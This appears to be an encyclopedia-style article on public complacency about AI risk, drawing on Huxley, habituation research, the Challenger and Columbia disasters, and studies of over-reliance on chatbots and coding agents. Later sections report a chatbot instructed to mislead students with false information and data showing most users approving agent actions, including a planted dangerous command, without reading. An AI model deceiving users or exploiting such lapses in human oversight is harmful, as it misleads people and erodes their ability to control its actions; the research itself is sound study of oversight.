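# Public awareness of AI risk, complacency, and Huxley's remark on taking new things for granted

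## What did Huxley say about getting used to new things, and when is calm about AI complacent?

Public awareness of AI risk is the extent to which people outside the field know that artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm and can say roughly what the harm would be. Some harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, are already familiar. Others have not happened yet and may never happen. The largest of these is existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers and pollsters try to find out how many people have heard of such dangers, how likely people think they are, and whether knowing about them changes what people do.

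In *Reflections on Progress* (1947), Aldous Huxley (1894–1963), the English novelist and essayist who wrote *Brave New World*, said that human beings "have an enormous capacity for taking things for granted". His remark can be quoted to support a common suspicion that public awareness of AI risk changes little because people get used to anything. But Huxley was writing about good things, so applying his remark to danger needs further argument.

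### The remark and its sources

The 1947 essay is about whether anybody feels progress. Huxley grants that parts of humanity had gained much more control over their surroundings in recent centuries. He denies that this amounts to human progress, which he measures by happiness, goodness and creativeness, and he complains that historians never say who experienced the progress they describe. Modern historians call the thirteenth century progressive, but moralists of the time complained of its decadence. English drama advanced from Kyd to Shakespeare while dispossessed peasants went hungry. And because every life rises, levels off and declines, he argues, about a third of the people alive at any time are in decline, even in a splendid age.

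In his remark about taking things for granted, Huxley explains why even people who gain from progress stop feeling it. Within months, or even days, he writes, they treat a new gadget or a new political or economic privilege as part of the existing order, and "every longed-for ceiling becomes a common floor". So people feel progress only intermittently, while an advance is new.

Quotations of Huxley tend to omit his further point that people come to think of the gain as their right and bitterly resent losing it, even for a while. People who take a thing for granted in Huxley's sense therefore still care about it, even though they have stopped paying attention to it.

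All of Huxley's examples of new things people take for granted are gains. The same essay also warns of harmful mutations from nuclear fission, pesticides that work only until resistant pests evolve, and newly ploughed land that turns into dust bowls, but he does not suggest that people had grown used to these hazards. In discussing them, he complains instead that human beings overrate their own cleverness.

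The better-known wording is "Most human beings have an almost infinite capacity for taking things for granted." WIST's *Quotations by*, a page on a quotation site, credits it to "Variations on a Philosopher", the long essay in Huxley's *Themes and Variations* (1950). That is probably right, but it rests on a compiler's entry and remains unconfirmed. The essay's subject does fit the remark. Ratner, in *Malthus and El Greco*, a review of the book for *The Harvard Crimson*, describes an essay built on the journals of Maine de Biran, a French philosopher who recorded his private thoughts and feelings and left out the public events of his time. Huxley returned to Biran in a 1959 lecture, "The Individual Life of Man", and he certainly used the phrase there. In the text that Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2021) put online, he tells his audience that man has "an almost infinite capacity for taking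 things for granted", and the remark about the ceiling that turns into a floor comes two sentences later.

The dates are easy to confuse because publishers reissued much of this material. *The Complete Works of Aldous Huxley*, an online bibliography, lists the 1947 essay in the January–February issue of the magazine *Vedanta and the West* and gives 1977 as the publication date of *The Human Situation*, the book of the 1959 lectures. Huxley had expressed the thought earlier, in a line WIST also quotes from his novel *Point Counter Point* (1928): "Habit converts luxurious enjoyments into dull and daily necessities."

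Huxley's remark about taking things for granted is easy to confuse with a similar one from *Brave New World Revisited* (1958). There he wrote that civil libertarians and rationalists who watched for tyranny had overlooked "man's almost infinite appetite for distractions". Goodreads' *Huxley Quotes* reproduces the passage. People can be distracted from something whether or not they know it well, but they take it for granted only once it is familiar. If the public ignores AI risk because there is always something more amusing to look at, the later remark applies and the earlier one does not.

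Huxley's 1959 lecture lists several reasons why people hardly feel progress: life is not itself progressive, people take things for granted, every child is born into the world as it then stands, and most people care chiefly about family, jealousy, sex and gossip. He says the last reason applies to bad news as well as good. He cites Samuel Johnson's claim that news of a lost battle never made anyone eat a worse dinner, and adds that news of a scientific breakthrough never made anyone eat a better one. He thought this mostly a blessing, though he wanted young people to follow public affairs intellectually so that they would be useful citizens. The point about private life suits AI risk rather better than his famous phrase about taking things for granted, because a remote public danger may leave people unmoved on the day they first hear of it, before they have had time to get used to it.

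### What it takes to extend the remark to threats

The idea that people will take the dangers of AI for granted, just as they take its comforts, involves three claims that Huxley did not make. The first is that people pay less attention to a danger as they keep encountering it, which psychologists study as habituation. The second is that they then judge the danger to be smaller, and the third is that they fail to take precautions as a result.

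People can stop thinking about a danger, believe it has gone away, or stop taking precautions, and any of these can happen without the others. A driver who has not thought about crashes for years still fastens the seat belt. A smoker may estimate the risk of cancer quite accurately, seldom think about it, and keep smoking. Someone who lives below a cracked dam may think about it every night and do nothing, because nothing they can do would help. So if people no longer talk about a danger, that is weak evidence that they think it has gone away, and even weaker evidence that they have stopped taking precautions.

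*Awareness* means having heard of a risk and knowing roughly what it is. *Risk perception* is a person's own judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or acts on. *Protective behaviour* is anything people do to reduce a risk, whether through private caution or collective action such as voting and protest. In cloned-voice fraud, for example, a caller imitates a relative and asks for money. A grandmother may know that such calls exist (awareness), think it quite likely that she will get one (risk perception), rank it far below her heating bill (salience), and still ring her grandson back on his own number before paying (protective behaviour). A pollster who asked only about her priorities would record her as unconcerned.

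*Complacency* means taking less precaution than one's own evidence about a risk would justify. By this definition, someone who has never come across the case for worrying about AI is uninformed rather than complacent. Someone who carries on after looking at the case carefully and finding it poor is not complacent either.

Writers on AI were accusing people of complacency well before most people had used a chatbot. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article, one version of which was titled "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines". They argued that creating AI could be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last, and that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks. Familiarity can explain little of the calm they objected to, because the machines they had in mind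 did not exist and nobody could have got used to them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came much closer to Huxley in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He remarked that AI wonders become routine, as people marvel at a new ability and soon expect the next one. This again concerns gains, with what once impressed people becoming the least they expect. By itself, it gives no reason to think that people bored by a chatbot's prose have also stopped worrying about what the technology could do.

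### How unlikely must a disaster be before one may ignore it?

Whether calm is complacent depends on how large the risk is. Ignoring meteorites on the way to work isn't complacent, because the chance of being hit is tiny. Experts disagree about how large the risk from AI is, so they also disagree about whether calm about it is complacent. Surveys of public feeling can't settle that disagreement.

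In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. This is ordinary expected-loss reasoning. Suppose a precaution costs *c*, the disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and the precaution lowers the probability of disaster by *d*. The precaution is worth taking when *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. If it would remove the danger altogether, then *d* is the probability of the disaster, and one may ignore the danger only when that probability is below *c*/*L*. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the threshold would be a thousand times lower.

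Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the elastic seals in the booster rockets, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

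The case also shows that a record without disasters can be weak evidence of safety. *Challenger*'s last flight was the twenty-fifth of the shuttle programme. On the engineers' figure, the chance of getting through the first 24 without a disaster was 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79%. On the management's figure, it was above 99.9%. Those 24 safe flights therefore favoured the management's estimate by a factor of only about 1.3, which is very little when the estimates differ a thousandfold. Anyone who grew much calmer with each safe launch was reading too much into it. Years of using AI without a catastrophe are even weaker grounds for calm, because the worry is mostly about systems more capable than those used so far.

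To judge how safe AI should be, Price looks to commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. The comparison is crude because flights repeat, and it is not obvious whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a new model, a year of use or the whole enterprise. But his conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Even if the limit were a thousand times looser, at 1 in 10,000, someone would need remarkable confidence to say that the danger from AI is smaller than that.

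His target was a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The editors described stories of extinction as fearmongering. They also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. A *Washington Post* article from the summer of 2023 quoted critics who accused people worried about doomsday of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and neglecting many others. On this view, people may well be complacent about the harms AI already causes, and talk of extinction makes that complacency worse.

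The suspicion about motives is the weakest part of this. A frightening story may be true even if a firm profits from it, and Price observes that organisations under pressure often attack the people who bring unwelcome warnings. The point about distraction is stronger. If attention is limited, worrying about extinction means neglecting other things, and *c* is larger than it looks. Price concedes that time and money are finite, but he argues that good regulation has to deal with near and distant risks together, and that decisions made now may narrow the choices available later. That answers people who say one must choose between them, but only experiments and surveys could show whether the public can worry about both at once.

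Price thinks the burden of proof is heavier for those who want to set existential risk aside. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's contrast between an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He thinks existential risk should be treated the way an emergency room treats a possible heart attack. He acknowledges that major scientists disagree about the risk and says he is not judging which side is right. He also had a stake in the subject, because he had been academic director of two Cambridge centres that study such questions.

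The argument still has a gap because it sets no lower limit on probability. Any story would qualify if its author made the disaster big enough. Price's separate advice to listen to experts rules out cranks' claims, but he says himself that experts are split on AI. The courtroom half of the comparison also deserves more weight than he gives it. Some precautions, such as funding research or testing a model before release, require little sacrifice, but halting a technology that might cure diseases would do real damage if the alarm were false. So the principle gives good grounds for investigating the danger, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the drastic remedies.

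It also applies more to some people than to others. Price wrote in 2023 that no institution yet existed to judge the risk from AI as NASA was supposed to judge the risk to *Challenger*, and that until one did, the responsibility fell on whoever could influence the discussion. *Nature*'s editors plainly could influence it. For most members of the public *d* is minute, because hardly anything one person does alone will change the odds of a catastrophe. Someone who rates the danger as serious and does nothing may be complacent, or may not know of a step worth taking. Someone who fails to check a suspicious phone call has no such excuse, since ringing back takes a minute and usually settles the matter.

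## Do people stop noticing new technologies and their dangers?

Someone who moves into a house under a flight path may be calm about the aeroplanes a year later for any of three reasons. They may no longer notice the noise because of habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. They may still hear every aeroplane but be as happy as they were before the move, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Or they may have learned not to expect a crash because there hasn't been one. All three look to a visitor like taking the aeroplanes for granted, but only the third involves a belief about danger, so only the third can be good or bad reasoning.

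Huxley's remark is about how people attend to and enjoy new things, and doesn't address what they conclude from years without an accident. Researchers have studied all three and found that people get used to much less than he suggested.

### Silence about unusual weather

Even the simplest habituation has limits. The neuroscientists Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer described its main features in 1966, mostly from animal studies. A weak stimulus loses its effect quickly, but a very strong one may never lose it, and a faded response tends to return after a break from the stimulus.

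In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied something closer to a public danger: whether people still remark on unusual temperatures after years of them. They collected the 2.18 billion Twitter posts that carried a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the ones about weather in each county and week. They compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Temperatures had moved well away from those averages in some counties and hardly at all in others, which let the researchers test the effect of repeated exposure.

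In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold drew no extra comment once a county had experienced it for more than five years in a row. Comment on humid heat faded even faster, although those estimates are less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had known two to eight years earlier, with the more recent of those years counting most.

The researchers then measured mood by scoring the emotional tone of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the tone more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped talking about them. People had come to expect these temperatures without becoming comfortable with them. Moore and colleagues also applied the moving baseline to climate projections for a future with very high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter over the century compared with the 1981–2010 average,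 but about a quarter of years come out cooler than expected when compared with people's recent memory.

Twitter users aren't the whole public, counting words is a crude way to measure mood, and the study tracked places rather than individuals. Still, it is some of the best evidence for extending Huxley's remark to harmful things. It supports the extension only partly, because people stopped remarking on the temperatures but continued to suffer from them.

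Gradual change makes this kind of forgetting easier, and a sudden change can interrupt it. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analysed 1,605 people's answers about how 2022 compared with earlier years. Those who had lived through more record-breaking hot days were more likely to think that daytime heat had got worse. The effect was small, at less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale for each record day, and the record days made no detectable difference to belief in climate change.

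### Happiness after good and bad luck

People who say that humans can get used to anything often have in mind *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. The psychologists compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents, and people who had experienced neither. They concluded that the winners were no happier than the third group, and that the accident victims were less unhappy than one might expect. The result fitted Brickman's earlier idea of a "hedonic treadmill", in which people always return to about the same level of happiness.

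The study's weakness is that it compared different people at one point in time, so Brickman and his colleagues could not know how happy anyone had been before. Clark, Diener and colleagues point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008) that outgoing people may be more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries. If the accident victims had started out unusually happy, they could have lost a lot of happiness and still looked nearly average afterwards. Measuring adaptation properly means following the same people from before the event until long after it.

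Clark and his colleagues studied six life events using twenty yearly waves of a German survey, from 1984 to 2003, which asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They found that satisfaction returned to its old level after marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but not for people who became and stayed unemployed, especially men. The five recoveries are somewhat uncertain, because the study inferred them from failing to detect a lasting effect, and it had only 123 cases of widowed men in which to detect one.

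Unemployment is the clearest exception to the hedonic treadmill. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. Those who lost their jobs recovered part of their former satisfaction but on average not all of it, even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted as strongly to a new spell of unemployment as people who had not.

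The evidence on disability is more mixed. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* covers 9,543 people in the United Kingdom who developed a long-standing illness or disability during a survey. Their life satisfaction fell a lot and then partly recovered, while their ratings of their own health stayed low for longer. Lucas found little recovery from disability in large German and British surveys, but other researchers found a good deal in one of the same data sets using a different statistical method, so the size of the recovery evidently depends on how it is measured. Lucas concludes, in an account from the Association for Psychological Science, that "adaptation is not inevitable".

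Even lottery winners do not fit the hedonic treadmill very well. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts, so only luck separated them. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a small gain that showed no sign of fading over the years. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Huxley may have been right that winners seldom feel their good fortune, but they still report slightly more satisfaction with their lives when asked.

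All these people were adjusting to something that had already happened to them. Someone who fears losing a job to AI is anticipating a harm, so we can't tell from research on hedonic adaptation whether that fear will fade. That research is still evidence against the assumption that a harm stops mattering once it is common.

### What can a thousand safe uses prove?

People can reasonably learn from a good safety record. Suppose that each use of a machine has the same probability *p* of causing serious harm, that one use has no effect on the next, and that people would notice any harm that occurred. Then the probability of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the value of *p* above which such a record would be surprising, because it would occur less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*,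 ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After ten safe uses, the risk could still be about one in four per use. (The approximation gives 30%, but it is rough when *n* is small.) After 1,000 safe uses, the upper limit is 0.3%. So a person who was nervous on the tenth use and relaxed on the thousandth has responded to evidence. People can also learn from each other's experience. If a million people had each used the machine 1,000 times without harm, the upper limit would be three in a billion per use.

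But if the risk really were at the 0.3% limit, someone who used the machine another 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of being harmed at least once. That limit is the highest risk the record doesn't rule out, and a sensible best guess would be lower. If we begin by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, the estimate after 1,000 safe uses is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. By the rule of three, the space shuttle's 24 safe flights were compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight, about twelve times the engineers' own estimate.

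The rule also depends on its assumptions. People who worked with asbestos could go many years without obvious harm because the cancers it causes usually take decades to appear, so those years didn't show that it was safe.

The assumption that every use carries the same risk fails for the gravest dangers of AI. Let *q* be the probability that some future system, far more capable than today's, causes a catastrophe. If each of *n* uses so far carried a risk *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which doesn't depend on *q*. Someone who puts *q* at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million both expected today's chatbots not to cause a catastrophe, so a thousand harmless conversations give neither of them a reason to change their mind.

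The record is informative if *p* and *q* are connected. If developers kept correctly predicting how each new model would behave, that would be some evidence that they could manage the next one, and repeated surprises would be evidence against it. But this evidence comes from tests and investigations of failures, which ordinary users rarely see. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find that it hasn't happened yet, whatever the risk was.

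### Near misses that look like successes

A count of safe uses can also include some that were safe only by luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn little from such near misses because they evaluate them as successes. In one experiment, they asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure.

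In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data about how often a piece of equipment failed, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who read that paragraph chose the riskier option more often. The researchers' analysis suggested that these people felt safer, though their stated estimates of the chance of failure may not have fallen. If so, they were not reasoning from the record in the way the rule of three requires.

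In research on floods and hurricanes that Newswise reported in 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who had experienced a near miss took fewer precautions against the next possible disaster. This was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

Near misses can make people less careful, but visible damage can prevent this. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had threatened but done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing about earlier storms. Hearing about a near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect. The harmless near miss seemed to make people less careful by making them more optimistic, without changing their general willingness to take risks.

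Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, report that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more care when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. A fallen tree that stops just short of the bedroom can be seen either way.

Most of these experiments used imaginary situations, so they are better evidence of how people judge a described storm than of what they do when a real one is coming. It can also be reasonable to find a near miss reassuring, as when a flood wall holds back a record flood, but it's a mistake to feel reassured about the wall when the flood merely turned aside. Tinsley has argued that near misses come before many, and perhaps most, man-made disasters. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't mean that most of them lead to disasters,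 since those that don't are seldom investigated.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-known study of people growing used to a technological danger is about experts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decision to launch *Challenger*, and at first she expected to find misconduct. The official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers", she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But she found from documents in the National Archives that NASA had followed its own procedures. Rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping, but engineers kept finding damage when the boosters came back. They made repairs, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

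In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In a repeating cycle, engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had accepted in the previous round rather than with what the original design allowed. Each step was small, so nobody had to decide all at once to accept the amount of damage that NASA was tolerating by 1986. The baseline shifted much as it did for Twitter users judging the weather.

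The signs were also hard to read at the time. Vaughan explains in a later chapter, *System Effects*, that after a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, which persuaded engineers they had fixed the fault. Some damage went beyond what they had thought acceptable, but in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect a repeat. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to confirm the boosters were working as predicted.

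In Vaughan's account, everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and their history, and engineers examined the problem repeatedly. But their judgement of how much the damage mattered changed, because they drew the wrong lesson from a good record. It would be a mistake to call this habituation, or to say that the agency stopped noticing, as people sometimes do. Drawing more attention to the O-rings would not have been enough.

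Funding and organisation contributed to the error. NASA depended on Congress for its annual funding and needed to keep to its schedule. It stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analyses, and the internal safety office depended on NASA for its budget. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F but lacked the data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

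The problem continued after seven people died on the shuttle *Challenger*. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the damage destroyed the craft on its return, killing another crew of seven. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the programme manager doubted that foam was the cause and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan, who worked on the investigation's staff, found that NASA had made many changes after *Challenger* but had never given its new safety office the independence that the *Challenger* inquiry had asked for. Later decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the other improvements.

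Still, such drift can vary. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied faults on unmanned NASA missions over two decades. According to BYU News's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), NASA recognised and reported more near misses when it emphasised safety and the importance of the project more. Most AI users have no launch schedule to keep or anomalies to sign off, so the lessons of *Challenger* apply more directly to the companies that build AI.

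### Dangers that people did not get used to

Cars are one danger that the public did come to accept. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how American cities in the 1920s held parades and put up monuments for children whom drivers had killed. Within a couple of decades most people had accepted that streets belonged to cars, although the number of deaths kept rising for much longer. Familiarity was only part of the reason. Motoring groups also worked hard to shift the blame to careless pedestrians, and cars were so useful that many people who might have objected soon owned one.

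Uneventful use does not always calm people. The first commercial nuclear reactors opened in the 1950s, but opposition grew in the 1970s. In 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a completed plant. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each renewed the alarm. Italians voted against nuclear power after both, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. People feared nuclear power even though coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity. After decades, the fear has eased in some countries as people have worried more about the climate and energy supply.

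Many people distrust genetically modified food, even though it has caused no disaster comparable to Chernobyl. American farmers have planted the crops on a large scale since 1996. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no sound evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Yet more than half of the European Union's member states used a 2015 law to stop farmers from growing the crops in all or part of their territory.

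A technology's good safety record reassures people only if they know they have been exposed to it. Drivers know when they have had a safe journey. But Americans ate unlabeled genetically modified ingredients for years, and Europeans mostly avoided them, so neither group built up reassuring experience. A year without incident near a nuclear reactor doesn't reassure people either, because they can't see radiation and any cancers it causes appear much later.

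People also tend to accept a danger more readily when they benefit from the technology. A driver benefits from the car every day, but the first modified crops mainly helped farmers, and shoppers could refuse them without losing much. Environmental groups also kept the dangers of reactors and modified crops in view by campaigning when neither was in the news, and every serious nuclear accident gave them new material. Psychologists add that people particularly dread some hazards, which makes those hazards harder to accept whatever the statistical risk.

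These cases show that fear of a technology doesn't always fade, but they are famous cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often it lasts. Alarm tends to fade when people encounter a technology often, see that it hasn't harmed them and benefit from it, and when its dangers grow slowly. It tends to last when the harm is hidden or delayed, when accidents leave visible damage, and when people can do without the technology or have organised to oppose it.

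AI meets some of the conditions under which people relax about a technology and some under which they keep fearing it. A chatbot that people use every day, with benefit and no obvious harm, is more like a car than a nuclear reactor, and people will probably relax about it. A long run of small failures that hurt nobody might well relax them further, as harmless hurricanes did in the experiments. Fear of losing control of a far more capable system is harder to predict, because everyday use doesn't test that fear.

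## Does everyday use of AI make people less careful with it?

People who relax about a chatbot may also stop checking its answers. Psychologists studying pilots and other operators of automatic systems described this problem long before chatbots existed. They call it automation complacency, which means checking a machine less when it has usually been right.

### How a reliable machine leads to missed errors

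A lawyer who uses AI to summarise contracts might at first compare every summary with the original and find hardly any mistakes. With other work waiting, she might then check only one summary in five, and later only the ones that look odd. The AI would still make mistakes at the same low rate, but most of them would now reach her clients. Because she would no longer be catching these mistakes, she would think the AI was more accurate than it is.

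This undermines the argument from a thousand safe uses, which assumed that people would notice any harm. If nobody checked the answers, some could have been wrong without anyone noticing.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the older experiments and concluded that automation complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the machine for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They found much the same for automation bias, in which people miss a problem that a decision aid failed to flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

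On this account, the problem is largely inattention. An operator may know that the machine makes mistakes and still not be looking when it makes one. In the normalisation of deviance, by contrast, the NASA engineers examined the damage and accepted it.

Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose a machine gets one answer in ten wrong, and a user who checks everything catches nine errors out of ten. One answer in a hundred is then an undetected error. If the machine improves to one error in a hundred and the user stops checking, the rate of undetected errors stays the same. The user saves a lot of time but gives up the chance to cut that rate to one in a thousand by continuing to check. Whether that is complacent depends on how much harm an error does compared with the time a check takes.

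Checking AI output too much also has drawbacks. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong output, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct output. It argues that under-reliance can do as much harm, although researchers have studied it less.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

Someone who accepts everything a machine produces seems to have good judgment as long as the machine is right, so experimenters have to plant errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual measures. Some researchers count how often people accept a wrong answer or drop their own first answer for the machine's, and others measure how far people move towards its advice.

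In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. (In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Some participants could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot.

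According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants who consulted a chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. So they noticed some errors, but not many. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate.

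Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but it became less common in their third experiment. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate of rejecting wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. Because the money and the feedback came together, it is unclear which of them helped.

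Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated feedback from experience. Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was a chatbot in most of the experiments. The researchers made the chatbot always right, always wrong or right half the time in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The researchers warned students in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

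In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to how persuasive the chatbot was.

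Those fifth conversations were about questions the students were unsure of, so their minds were easy to change. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

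Jones and colleagues stress that reliance began high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. Repeated conversations without feedback did not increase it, which counts against the idea that people trust a machine more with every use. But the third experiment also found something close to automation complacency. Seeing proof of the chatbot's good record made students much more likely to follow it into a mistake (67%, against 38% of students who used an equally good chatbot but saw no proof).

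The students in the second experiment followed the bad chatbot as readily as the good one, though afterwards they rated it as wrong more often. They had some awareness of the risk, but over those few minutes it did not make them more careful.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger in some ways. Jones and colleagues told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, including by giving false information, and forbade the students to look anything up during the initial questions. In ordinary life people can check another source, although they may not bother. *The Decision to Verify* cites an earlier experiment in which people answering medical questions checked facts less when they had access to AI. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile. It also notes that people can change how much they rely on a machine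 without reporting a change in trust, so asking whether they trust AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

### Do experienced users supervise AI agents less?

Besides answering questions, an AI agent runs programs, edits files and sends messages, so a mistake can do damage before anyone notices it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before each such action unless the user told it not to.

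Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's request and the point where the agent stops.)

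Anthropic's researchers think experienced users still supervised the agent, but did so by watching and stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving every step. That is plausible, since a manager who stops reading every draft may still notice a bad one. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so less intervention was compatible with better work.

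However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Users who have switched off approvals can no longer stop a bad step by refusing permission, so they would have to interrupt somewhat more often even if they were no more watchful. In about a third of interruptions users were supplying missing information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder was more sceptical of the figures, observing that experienced users gave the agent more freedom but did not intervene much more often. Even they didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and the data can't show how many of those turns should have been interrupted.

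Experienced users may also have been enthusiasts who were willing to trust the agent from the start. The comparison covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the results in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may have attempted harder tasks, and that some people were just changing a default setting that didn't suit them.

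Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides better evidence that people stop reading permission requests. It reports that users approved 97% of them. That alone proves little, because a careful person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. So the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, which replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

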